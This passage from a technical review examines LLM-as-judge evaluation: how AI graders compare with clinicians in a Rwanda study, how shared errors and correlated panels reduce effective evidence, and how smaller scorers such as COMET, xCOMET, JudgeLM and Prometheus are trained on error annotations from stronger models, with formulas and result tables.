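Williams and colleagues called a grader equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they were at least 95% certain that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. The article gives two different counts for GPT-5, 1 and 2. Some of the failures came from grading too harshly or too leniently, which a developer could correct. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on 8.

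The demographic bias criterion measured how far an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or wealth. The clinicians saw problems in some answers, but the AI graders gave nearly every answer full marks. Correcting for harshness can't fix this error. Rerunning the graders would not have revealed it either, because their scores hardly changed between runs, with an average kappa of 0.90 across all criteria.

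The study does not show whether the graders ignored the criterion or had a different idea of what counts as bias. To help find out, the developer could plant an error in a sound answer, such as advice to give poorer patients a less effective drug when both drugs are free, and have the answer graded again. If the score stays at 5, the grader isn't applying the criterion. If it drops, the grader can recognise blatant bias, and the prompt probably needs examples of the subtler kind that the clinicians noticed.

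All the graders except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, and most favoured long answers more than the clinicians did. When an answer was longer by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. The prompt included an instruction not to let length affect the scores. Longer answers may be more complete, but greater completeness should have raised the clinicians' scores too.

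The clinicians are not a perfect reference either. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a human had written the answer, and they favored human answers more strongly than any AI grader favored AI answers. Most of them had only three years' experience. Williams and colleagues also gave the AI graders a simple prompt and did not try to improve it. The graders might well do better with local guidelines in the prompt.

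### When two graders make the same mistake

The AI graders in Rwanda agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians (average kappa 0.53 versus 0.22). A developer who checked one AI grader's full marks on demographic bias against a second AI grader would have found strong support for them.

A developer can measure this risk by counting shared errors. Suppose two graders give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% and 18% of 1,000 answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

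$$0.20 \times 0.18 \times 1{,}000 = 36$$

answers. If both are in fact wrong on 130, their errors have common causes. The graders then agree on 880 answers, 750 where both are right and 130 where both are wrong, so 15% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. With independent errors it would be 5%.

One common cause of shared errors is that some answers are hard to grade. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are hard, and one grader gets 60% of them wrong while the other gets 50% wrong. Each gets 10% of the other 800 wrong, so their overall error rates are 20% and 18%. If their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on $200 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 60$ hard answers and $800 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 8$ easy ones. Difficulty raises the expected number of shared errors from 36 to 68, and the other 62 need another explanation.

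Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, make this correction for every pair among 18 models. They estimate the difficulty $d_t$ of question $t$ from the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong, and then each model's chance $p$ of failing a question that difficult. Their index for models $i$ and $j$ over $T$ questions is

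$$\text{BEI}_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (1-d_t)\,(Y_{it}Y_{jt} - p_{it}p_{jt})$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket is the joint failure that occurred minus the one expected, and the factor $1-d_t$ gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. A second index checks whether the models also chose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would explain.

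Kuai and colleagues computed these indices on biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models grade answers about law and business. Graders were more likely to accept wrong answers from models that shared their errors. The index correlated at 0.51 with the drop in a grader's precision for a particular model, and at 0.44 when the answers were about mathematics. But without the extra weight for easy questions, the two correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.03, so the result depends heavily on that weighting. Precision also drops when a candidate is weak, because there are more wrong answers to accept. Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, so their result is firmer evidence that graders favour models like themselves.

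The uncorrected count is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a second grader. If both graders misgrade the same answers, the second one doesn't help, whether the answers are hard to grade or the graders share training data.

### What a larger panel adds

The same reasoning applies to a vote among many graders. If the errors of $k$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average vote is only as stable as that of

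$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of those 51 may be mistakes in the reference labels, but there was also a clear common tendency, since about half of the unanimous errors involved calling something a contradiction when it was not.

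Choosing a more varied panel helps less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models gave as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not by themselves explain the shared errors. It also warns against counting every vote as a separate observation. If ten graders each judge 100 pairs, a significance test should treat their 1,000 votes as 100 observations.

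A panel can still be useful when its members' biases cancel out, as a harsh grader's and a lenient grader's might. In Rwanda, an equally weighted average of the five graders matched the clinicians on only one criterion. With weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores, the average matched on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. This result is probably optimistic, because Williams and colleagues chose and tested the weights on the same scores. The weighted average still did not match the clinicians on demographic bias, because no weighting can recover a problem that is missing from every grader's scores.

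Kuai and colleagues tested their weights on separate questions. A majority vote of three graders was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate graders raised this to 88.1%. Also giving less weight to graders that shared errors raised it only to 88.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from weighting graders by accuracy, which a developer can measure on the same human-graded anchor set used to find shared errors.

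## Training a smaller scorer on error annotations

A smaller scorer costs money before it grades its first output. The developer has to pay the strong grader for training annotations, people for a test set, and someone to do the training. If these fixed costs come to $F$, and one grade costs $c_g$ from the strong grader and $c_s$ from the scorer, the scorer has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_g - c_s}$$

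outputs. Suppose the fixed costs are 2,000 dollars, the strong grader costs 2 cents per output and the scorer 0.05 cents. These prices are invented, but they give $2{,}000/0.0195 \approx 103{,}000$ outputs. A company that grades ten million search results a day, as LinkedIn wants to, would get there in 15 minutes. A research group that grades 1,000 answers a month would need more than eight years.

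The result depends heavily on prices. If a new strong grader does the same work for 0.2 cents, break-even moves to 1.3 million outputs. The developer also has to pay part of the fixed cost again whenever it changes the grading form or starts grading a new kind of output. Some methods cost far more than this example. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) used 48 Nvidia H200 processors almost continuously for ten weeks. At an assumed 3 dollars per processor-hour, that is about 240,000 dollars, which would take 12 million outputs to recover. This total covers every model in the study, so a single scorer would cost much less.

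### Preparing the training data

The work usually goes in this order:

1. Collect outputs from the systems that the scorer will have to grade.
2. Have the strong grader list the errors in each output.
3. Reject records that a program cannot read, or that quote words the output doesn't contain.
4. Compare the severities with people's on a sample, and adjust them.
5. Decide what the scorer should predict, and convert the records into that form.
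6. Train the scorer.
7. Test it on human-annotated outputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

Collecting outputs at random can waste most of the annotation budget, because good models make few serious mistakes. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that an early version of Cohere's translation model handled more than 90% of their training documents without a major error. They kept only the difficult documents to train the translator, but a scorer also needs errors to learn from. The test set should keep the natural mix of good and faulty outputs, because a scorer trained mostly on faulty ones may mark errors in good ones too.

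Malformed annotations can be common. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, could parse only about 70% of GPT-4 Turbo's annotations, compared with around 90% for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the model to valid output during generation. A developer who discards malformed annotations should check whether they come mainly from long outputs, because the scorer would then be trained on too few long outputs.

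A quotation may also match several places in the text. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) report in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that 21% of the spans people had marked in one set of English–German translations occurred more than once. They had their model add neighbouring words until the quotation was unique. This raised character F1 by only 0.08 percentage points, because the repeated spans are mostly commas and short words. The added words could matter more when a developer wants to automatically correct a chatbot answer that gives the same wrong number twice and the right one once.

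### A score, a label for every word, or a list

Take the reply about Apollo 11 again, which lost 11 points for its wrong year (1968), its clumsy phrase and the missing third astronaut.

The simplest scorer learns to predict this number. If the target is $s$ and the scorer predicts $\hat{s}$, the usual training loss is

$$L_{\text{score}} = (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

The Apollo reply has a target of 11, so a prediction of 8 gives a loss of 9, and training adjusts the model to reduce such losses. This kind of scorer is fast because it outputs only one number. But a reply with eleven trivial slips has the same target, so the scorer has to learn from many examples which words are penalized.

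COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a well-known scorer of this type for translation, and it normally learns from human judgements. Google's MetricX-25 is another, which Juraska and colleagues built from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model. They trained it on two kinds of human score, ratings from 0 to 100 and MQM penalties, with a label in the input to show which kind to predict. A model trained on both kinds predicted each about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. A developer with a few human grades and many AI grades could label them in the same way, although Juraska and colleagues tried this only with human scores.

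A scorer can instead label every token, meaning a word or part of a word, as correct, minor or major. If $h_t$ is the right label for token $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tokens}} = -\sum_t \log p(h_t)$$

Suppose "1968" is one token and the scorer gives it a 70% chance of being a major error, which is the correct label. That token adds $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ to the loss, and a higher probability would add less. In *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) train one model on both a score and token labels, using the squared loss for the score. xCOMET, published by Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues in 2024, also produces both.

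Token labels suit small, local mistakes. Geng and colleagues merge neighbouring faulty words into one span and give it the worst severity among them, so two adjacent errors become one. The method is a poor fit for chatbot answers because an omission, such as the missing astronaut, has no token to label, and a faulty argument may stretch over several sentences.

The third option is to have the scorer write out the error list. For a list whose tokens are $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

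$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

where every probability also depends on the output being graded. This is how developers ordinarily train language models on text, so the list can hold types, omissions and explanations. It also takes longer to produce than a number, and it can go wrong as text. GemSpanEval, Google's scorer of this kind, sometimes repeated itself until its output was unreadable, and Juraska and colleagues then used an earlier version's output instead.

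Smaller scorers have been trained on error lists from stronger models since 2023. For InstructScore, Wenda Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write faulty translations and explain the errors. TIGERScore, from the same year, was trained on error analyses by OpenAI's models and also covered other tasks, such as summarisation. The table lists the source of each scorer's labels.

| Scorer | What it outputs | Source of the labels |
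|---|---|---|
| COMET | Score | People |
| MetricX-25 | Score | People, plus a few artificial examples |
| xCOMET | Score and token severities | People |
| GemSpanEval | Error list | People |
| InstructScore | Error list with explanations | GPT-4 |
| TIGERScore | Error list with explanations | OpenAI's models |
| COMET as retrained by Wang and colleagues | Score | GPT-4o |

Evidence from xCOMET suggests that a developer who needs only a score does better to train a model to predict it directly. Lyu and colleagues compared xCOMET's direct score with one calculated from its own token labels. On a measure of how well each score ranks translation systems, where guessing gives about 0.5, the direct score reached 0.84 and the calculated one 0.76. Without a reference translation, the figures were 0.83 and 0.69. Scores calculated from error lists can be stronger, since one reached 0.85 when Lyu and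 colleagues prompted an ordinary language model for the list.

Neither xCOMET nor GemSpanEval is clearly better at marking translation errors. With a reference translation, xCOMET's largest version averaged a character F1 of 20.5% over three language pairs, and GemSpanEval averaged 20.3%. Training on human error annotations didn't always help. On Japanese–Chinese, Gemma 3 reached 28.4% without extra training, while GemSpanEval, which is built from it, reached 25.3%. Juraska and colleagues attribute this to annotators' habits, which vary a great deal between years and languages.

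### Labels from people or from a model

If human annotations are this inconsistent, a scorer might learn more from a model's annotations. Kocmi and colleagues concluded this about Cohere's translation model, which they also trained to find errors. They say, without giving figures, that training on human labels alone made it only marginally better than the baseline, so they switched to annotations by a strong grader model. These annotations tag the faulty words with the severity and, in some of the data, the error type.

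Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, on about 193,000 translations with error annotations written either by humans or by the model itself. For its own annotations, the model wrote 256 error lists for each translation, and a program kept the list that agreed best with the others on average. The table shows results for WMT's 2024 data, all with the list loss above. The middle column measures how well the scores order different translations of the same sentence.

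| Training labels | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations | Marking errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.396 |
| People's | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.454 |
| The model's own, one round | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| The model's own, two rounds | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.560 |

The model's own labels did at least as well as people's on nearly every measure, even though people's annotations were also the standard for the test. The advantage in marking errors is probably somewhat inflated, because lists were kept or discarded based on a closely related measure. A third round improved results little or made them worse.

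This selection doesn't remove a mistake that appears in most of the 256 lists, but training did correct one such mistake, the model's tendency to mark too many errors as major. Before training, the model marked as many major errors as minor ones, while people marked 0.58 major errors for every minor one. Lyu and colleagues' best self-trained version marked 0.63 major errors for every minor one. It still reported 45% more errors than people did, while a version trained on people's annotations reported 30% fewer.

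The experiment shows that a scorer can be trained without human labels, but because the teacher and student are the same size, it does not show that a small scorer can match a strong grader. It also involved only one base model and three language pairs.

### Replacing COMET's human labels with GPT-4o's

In a study published in March 2026, Wang and colleagues came closer to what most developers want to do. They used GPT-4o as the strong grader and trained COMET, a much cheaper scorer, on GPT-4o's annotations.

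Wang and colleagues' first prompt, which had no examples, made GPT-4o far too strict. On Chinese–English translations, it marked 3.29 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.59. When the researchers checked a sample, they found that most of these errors were real. For example, GPT-4o flagged "The battery is working" as a translation of a phrase that means the battery is in use. It was right to flag the translation but too severe in calling the error major.

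The final prompt explains each error type and includes two worked examples, one of which contains an omission, an error type GPT-4o had never reported before. It also has GPT-4o rate severity from 1 to 5 instead of as "minor" or "major". Wang and colleagues then discarded every error rated 1 or 2, counted a 3 as minor and counted a 4 or 5 as major. This left 1,307 errors in 942 segments, or 1.39 per segment.

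With the usual MQM weights, the new prompt and the cut-off lowered GPT-4o's average penalty from 8.5 points per segment to 2.9, the same as the average from human marks. But the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.485 to 0.504, so GPT-4o became only slightly better at telling which translations were worse.

Wang and colleagues then annotated 20,703 Chinese–English and 10,121 English–German segments. For each language pair, they trained one COMET model on GPT-4o's annotations and one on human annotations, and compared both models' scores with human scores on other segments. Spearman's correlation, the measure in the last two columns, works like Pearson's but uses only the order of the scores.

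| Test segments | Number | Pearson, human labels | Pearson, GPT-4o labels | Spearman, human labels | Spearman, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all | 4,806 | 0.470 | 0.513 | 0.410 | 0.381 |
| Quality 0.9–1.0 | 2,592 | 0.019 | −0.157 | 0.020 | −0.128 |
| Quality 0.8–0.9 | 910 | 0.063 | −0.005 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Quality below 0.8 | 1,304 | 0.434 | 0.523 | 0.425 | 0.526 |
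| English–German, all | 1,187 | 0.503 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.188 |
| Quality 0.9–1.0 | 796 | −0.041 | −0.135 | −0.012 | −0.190 |
| Quality 0.8–0.9 | 145 | 0.055 | −0.034 | 0.004 | −0.047 |
| Quality below 0.8 | 216 | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.565 | 0.606 |

According to the paper's text, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a higher Pearson correlation than training on human labels for both language pairs, but the paper's table shows this only for Chinese–English. For English–German, training on human labels gave better results on both measures.

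For Chinese–English, training on GPT-4o's labels gave the higher Pearson correlation but the lower Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation gives a lot of weight to the few translations with very low scores, and the GPT-4o-trained model was better at scoring those. Swapping the ranks of two nearly perfect translations can lower the Spearman correlation as much as swapping those of two terrible ones, and more than half of the test segments were nearly perfect.

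Each model was trained only once, so a different random seed might change these figures. The human reference scores are also weak. Wang and colleagues compared annotators who had scored the same Chinese–English segments. The pair with the most segments in common (1,049) had a correlation of 0.04, and the highest correlation among pairs that shared at least 100 segments was 0.29.

### Why the correlation turned negative

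Among the nearly perfect translations, the GPT-4o-trained models tended to give lower scores to those that people had scored higher. GPT-4o had reported errors in translations that people accepted, but this over-reporting alone can't produce a negative correlation. An example with ten imaginary translations shows why. People find nothing wrong with five of them and one minor error in each of the other five.

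- If the grader adds a false major error to all ten, every penalty rises by 5 points and the correlation doesn't change.
- If the grader misses all the minor errors and adds a false major error to two translations in each group, the correlation is zero.
- If it misses the minor errors and adds false major errors to three of the flawless translations and one of the others, the correlation is −0.41.

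The false alarms must therefore fall more often on the translations that people prefer. Short sentences could cause this. People rarely mark anything in a sentence like "The battery is working", but they are more likely to mark a minor error in a longer one. If GPT-4o overrates the severity of loose wording in short sentences, its labels would tend to go against people's preferences. This is a guess, and Wang and colleagues don't report how false alarms vary with length.

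Discarding errors of severity 1 and 2 may have made the problem worse, because nearly perfect translations differ mainly in small errors and the cut-off removes many of these from the labels. The errors that remain in good translations are then more likely to be ones whose severity GPT-4o exaggerated. This explanation fits the overall error count better than simple over-reporting does, since GPT-4o with the final prompt listed slightly fewer errors per segment than people did.

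Without training anything, a developer can check whether the smaller scorer's negative correlation comes from its labels by correlating the strong grader's scores with human scores among good outputs only. If that correlation is also negative, the labels are at fault, and if it is positive, the problem arose in training. Even the models trained on human labels could hardly tell good translations apart, with correlations close to zero, so using GPT-4o's labels instead only made the correlation slightly negative.

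This would matter most to someone comparing two strong systems, whose outputs are mostly good. In both language pairs, the GPT-4o-trained model was better for finding bad translations that need repair.

### When the training errors are artificial

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate translations from real systems. A developer can also add errors to correct text, as InstructScore did with GPT-4. The developer then knows the labels from the start, but the errors may look nothing like those in the outputs the scorer will grade. Geng and colleagues call this distribution shift. It can affect the outputs, when the planted errors are unnatural, and the labels, when they don't match what people would mark.

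To fix this, they have one translation model produce the faulty text, which stays close to a human translation but has mistakes of its own. A second translation model then estimates the probability of each word that differs from the human version, and less probable words get a higher severity. Finally, a program extends the marks from single words to whole phrases, since people usually mark phrases.

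Geng and colleagues trained the same kind of scorer on three sorts of artificial data, with and without human annotations added afterwards. Leaving out the human annotations lowered the results by an average of 15.7 points for an older method that replaces random words, 7.6 for InstructScore's data and 6.6 for their own method. These figures don't measure the shift alone, because any model trained on less data can be expected to do somewhat worse. InstructScore's data had only 10,000 examples, while the other two sets had 500,000 each. When Geng and colleagues cut their own data to 10,000 examples, the scorer trained on it still did 14.3 points better than the one trained on InstructScore's data at ranking translations, but 1.8 points worse at labelling words.

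The clearest finding is that a scorer does better when the model that produced the output does not also mark its errors. When one translation model judged its own output, it marked only 1.6% as faulty, and the scorer trained on those annotations had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human scores. When a stronger model judged the same output, it marked 19.2%, and the correlation rose to 0.36. Part of that gain comes from the stronger model's greater skill. But using a different model of about the same strength as the first also raised the correlation, to 0.30, so having a model judge its own output lowers the correlation too.

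These labels came from word probabilities, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own words. A prompted AI grader might be less affected. But because of the self-preference described in the previous section, it is safer to have one company's model annotate another's outputs than its own.

These results suggest that, for chatbot answers, it is better to collect real outputs and annotate their errors. Planted errors are still useful for faults that real outputs rarely contain. Juraska and colleagues made such examples a small share of MetricX-25's training data, including fluent translations of the wrong text and translations with missing punctuation.

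### What an error list adds to a bare score

A strong grader would use less compute if it gave each output a score instead of listing its errors. The best test of whether error locations are worth having comes from *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). Its method, Cliff, trains a small model to solve mathematics and programming problems, not to score outputs, and uses a larger model's error locations directly as the reward.

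In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the small model attempts a problem several times, and every token in an attempt gets the same reward, depending on whether the final answer is right. A solution that first goes wrong in the last line gets the same penalty on every token as one that is nonsense from the start. With Cliff, the larger model finds the first mistake, and only the tokens from there on get the full penalty.

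Suppose two of eight attempts are right, all are equally long, and each failed attempt goes wrong halfway through. With $\mu$ as the share of right answers and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, the ordinary method gives each token in the right attempts $(1-\mu)/\sigma \approx 1.73$ and each token in the failed attempts $-\mu/\sigma \approx -0.58$. Cliff first sets the correct half of each failed attempt to zero, then subtracts 0.22 from every token's value to bring the average back to zero. Right attempts end up at 1.52, the correct halves of failed attempts at −0.22 and the incorrect halves at −0.79. The correct steps in a failed attempt are still penalised, but less than under the ordinary method. When Han and colleagues rewarded these steps strongly instead, the model wrote longer solutions and got fewer problems right.

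Han and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger model judged only whether the attempt was right, to separate the benefit of locating the first mistake from that of having a larger model as grader. With a leading commercial-grade model as the teacher, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% in maths when the teacher judged only correctness and 65.7% when it located the first mistake. Across six combinations of teacher and student, locating the mistake added 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points in maths and 0 to 1.2 points in programming.

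The error locations didn't have to be exact to train the smaller scorer. On a small set of solutions annotated by humans, Qwen3-32B placed the first mistake an average of 3.3 sentences away from the human's mark, even when it had a correct solution for comparison. When the comparison solution was incorrect, its accuracy in judging whether an attempt was right fell from 91% to 60%. Han and colleagues therefore used the larger model's judgements only on problems it had solved correctly.

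Cliff has no error types or severities, so it shows only that knowing where an output goes wrong can be more useful than an overall verdict. It also depends on a wrong step in a proof invalidating the steps after it. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer doesn't invalidate the next paragraph, so a reward for that kind of text would have to account for every error, not just the first.

None of the studies in this section isolates what error types add. Wang and colleagues recorded types but calculated the training scores from severities alone. GemSpanEval predicts types, but the competition it was entered in did not count them. Lyu and colleagues left types out both when choosing training lists and when testing the results, because no accepted measure covers them. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same scorer on the same outputs with each of four kinds of label: bare scores,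 scores calculated from severities, error lists without types, and full error lists.

For now, the case for collecting detailed error lists is practical. A developer who has stored them can change the weights or drop weak errors without running the strong grader again, as Wang and colleagues did when they tried several ways of converting the five severity levels into minor and major errors. If the errors are also labeled by type, the developer can drop a whole category, such as style. That depends on accurate labels, however, and in their tests GPT-4o's style errors matched people's with an F1 of only 0.24, compared with 0.51 for accuracy errors.

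## How much accuracy the smaller scorer keeps

A smaller scorer never matches all of its teacher's grades, and its accuracy depends on which ones differ. Many developers report only how often the scorer and teacher agree, because they can measure this without human grades.

### Agreement with the teacher and with people

In the first section's example, the teacher gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 80 answers out of 100, and a scorer that matched 90 of its verdicts could be right on anything from 70 to 90. More generally, let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $d$ the share of answers on which the scorer disagrees with it, and $x$ the share on which they disagree and the teacher is wrong. The scorer's accuracy is then

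$$s = a - (d - x) + x = a - d + 2x$$

To be as accurate as its teacher, the scorer has to be right in half of their disagreements. It won't be if its copying mistakes are random, because most of the teacher's verdicts are correct, so most of the mistakes will replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. If the verdict can also be a tie, the scorer may be even less accurate than the formula implies, since it can disagree with a wrong teacher and still be wrong.

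Chang and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on GPT-5's verdicts to grade how-to instructions. It agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of answers but with the majority of human annotators on only 80.5%. Five large graders agreed with the human majority on between 76.5% and 83.0% of 200 examples, so the small scorer falls within their range, and the ten-point gap doesn't mean that training lost ten points of accuracy. With only 200 examples, chance alone could produce a gap of several points.

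### Results near GPT-4's in 2023

In 2023, several teams trained small scorers for chatbot answers and reported results close to GPT-4's. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to about 100,000 questions, for roughly $4,000. They trained three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot, on these grades. The largest, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of held-out pairs.

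One version of the scorer agreed with its teacher model just over 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues point out that this exceeds 82%, the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench, but the comparison means little because the 82% measures how often people agree with each other, and about different answers. The 33-billion-parameter scorer agreed with people on 75% of pairs in a test set with human verdicts from a similar project, PandaLM.

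That was higher than the 66% listed for the student's teacher, GPT-4, but the 66% came from the PandaLM team's own earlier test. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of GPT-4 on the same test set in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, and it scored 76%.

The scorer's size mattered more than the amount of training data. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 100,000.

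Auto-J and Prometheus are two other well-known scorers from 2023. Auto-J can either compare two answers or grade one, while Prometheus grades single answers against written criteria. Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets. The first three columns give the percentage of verdicts that match the reference, and the last gives the correlation with the reference scores.

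| Grader | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On their own test sets, JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about three points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. However, the reference scores in Prometheus's test came from an earlier version of GPT-4, whose scores Prometheus was trained on. The result shows that Prometheus matches that version's scores more closely than the later GPT-4 does, but not which of the two grades better. PandaLM's and Auto-J's tests use human verdicts, and GPT-4 beat all four scorers on both.

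### Other formats and misleading answers

Each scorer usually trailed GPT-4 by more on other scorers' tests than on its own. JudgeLM trailed by 2 points on its own test, 8 on PandaLM's and 12 on Auto-J's. Accuracy fell most when the format changed. When Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus directly which of two answers was better, it matched the reference on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. Having it grade each answer separately and comparing the two grades raised this to the 54% in the table. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, was much less affected by the change.

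None of the four scorers had learned to judge conversations with several turns. On MT-Bench, which includes such conversations, they were right 49–55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

The smaller scorers did worst on LLMBar, a test that pairs an answer that follows the instructions with one that doesn't. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is designed to look better, for example by being longer or more fluent. The scorers got only 17–47% right on those parts, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 got 64–77%. On the fifth part, where the wrong answer isn't designed to look better, the scorers got 53–70% and GPT-4 got 94%. A scorer can evidently do well on its own test by preferring polished text, as long as the polished answers in that test are usually better.

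New instructions had little effect on the scorers either. When prompted to give an explanation before a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the output format they had learned. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. The examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on that test by 11 points, so this second result is weaker evidence against small scorers than the size of JudgeLM's drop suggests.

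Huang and colleagues conclude that training turns a language model into a classifier for one narrow task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, an older kind of model about a twentieth the size of the smallest scorers, to choose a verdict without writing any text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, one point less than JudgeLM. The argument is convincing for these four scorers, but they all started from models that are weak by current standards, and most learned only one format. A better base model with more varied training might not have the same limits.

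### When the answers come from stronger models

A scorer learns from the answers of particular chatbots, which newer chatbots soon replace. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a scorer after that change. They used questions with known answers: 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR collection and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from science to law.

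Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, the four weaker models were right 17–26% of the time and the five stronger ones, most of them newer, 42–50%. Singh and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model, so that a scorer couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. They trained one set of scorers on the weaker models' answers and another on the stronger models', with 70,000 maths pairs in each training set.

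The scorers started from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o provided explanations and verdicts for the training pairs, and the researchers used them in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the scorer to reproduce explanations that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to make those explanations more likely than ones that had led to the wrong verdict.
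- The combined recipe did both at once.

A verdict counted as correct only if the scorer picked the right answer with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for scorers trained with DPO, on maths problems that weren't in the training data. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the models whose answers the scorer judged.

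| Answers used in training | Llama-3.1-8B, weak | Llama-3.1-8B, strong | Ministral-8B, weak | Ministral-8B, strong | Mistral-24B, weak | Mistral-24B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 29.1 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Weak models' | 39.4 | 33.9 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Strong models' | 39.6 | 40.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Weak, then strong | 40.1 | 37.2 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |

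Every scorer trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Across the three recipes, the loss in maths ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The untrained base models also did 3 to 5 points worse on the strong models' answers, so outdated training data can't fully explain the loss. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

In a fairer test, on the same strong models' answers, scorers trained on strong models' answers did better than those trained on weak models' answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With DPO or the combined recipe, the gain was at least 4 points and made up for all or nearly all of the loss. With supervised fine-tuning alone, retraining recovered only 0.3 of the 4.1 points Llama had lost and half of the 4.0 points Ministral had lost. The retrained scorers also remained usable on the weak models' answers, where their accuracy changed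 by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried a less expensive alternative to training a new scorer from scratch, giving the old scorer one more round of training on strong models' answers. On those answers, the updated scorers were still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind the ones trained from scratch. The update improved the Llama scorer by 3.3 points and the Mistral scorer by 0.7, and did not improve the Ministral scorer. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the update largely removes the advantage of training from scratch. The "refresh advantage" that approaches zero in the paper compares the updated scorer with the old one, so a value near zero means that the update hardly helped.

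Some scorers had more trouble with new questions than with new answers. On strong models' answers, Mistral-24B with the combined recipe scored 81.3% when it had seen the questions, but not the answers, in training, and 71.1% when the questions were new. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder in general. The trained scorer had probably learned something about the solutions to the old ones. Any test that reuses training questions will therefore make a scorer look better than it is. Most of the other scorers also did worse on new questions, by 2 to 9 points in maths.

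All the effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, with two base models. Scorers trained on weak models' answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong models' answers, while scorers trained on strong models' answers gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Scorers lost 1.1 to 4.5 points on new questions.

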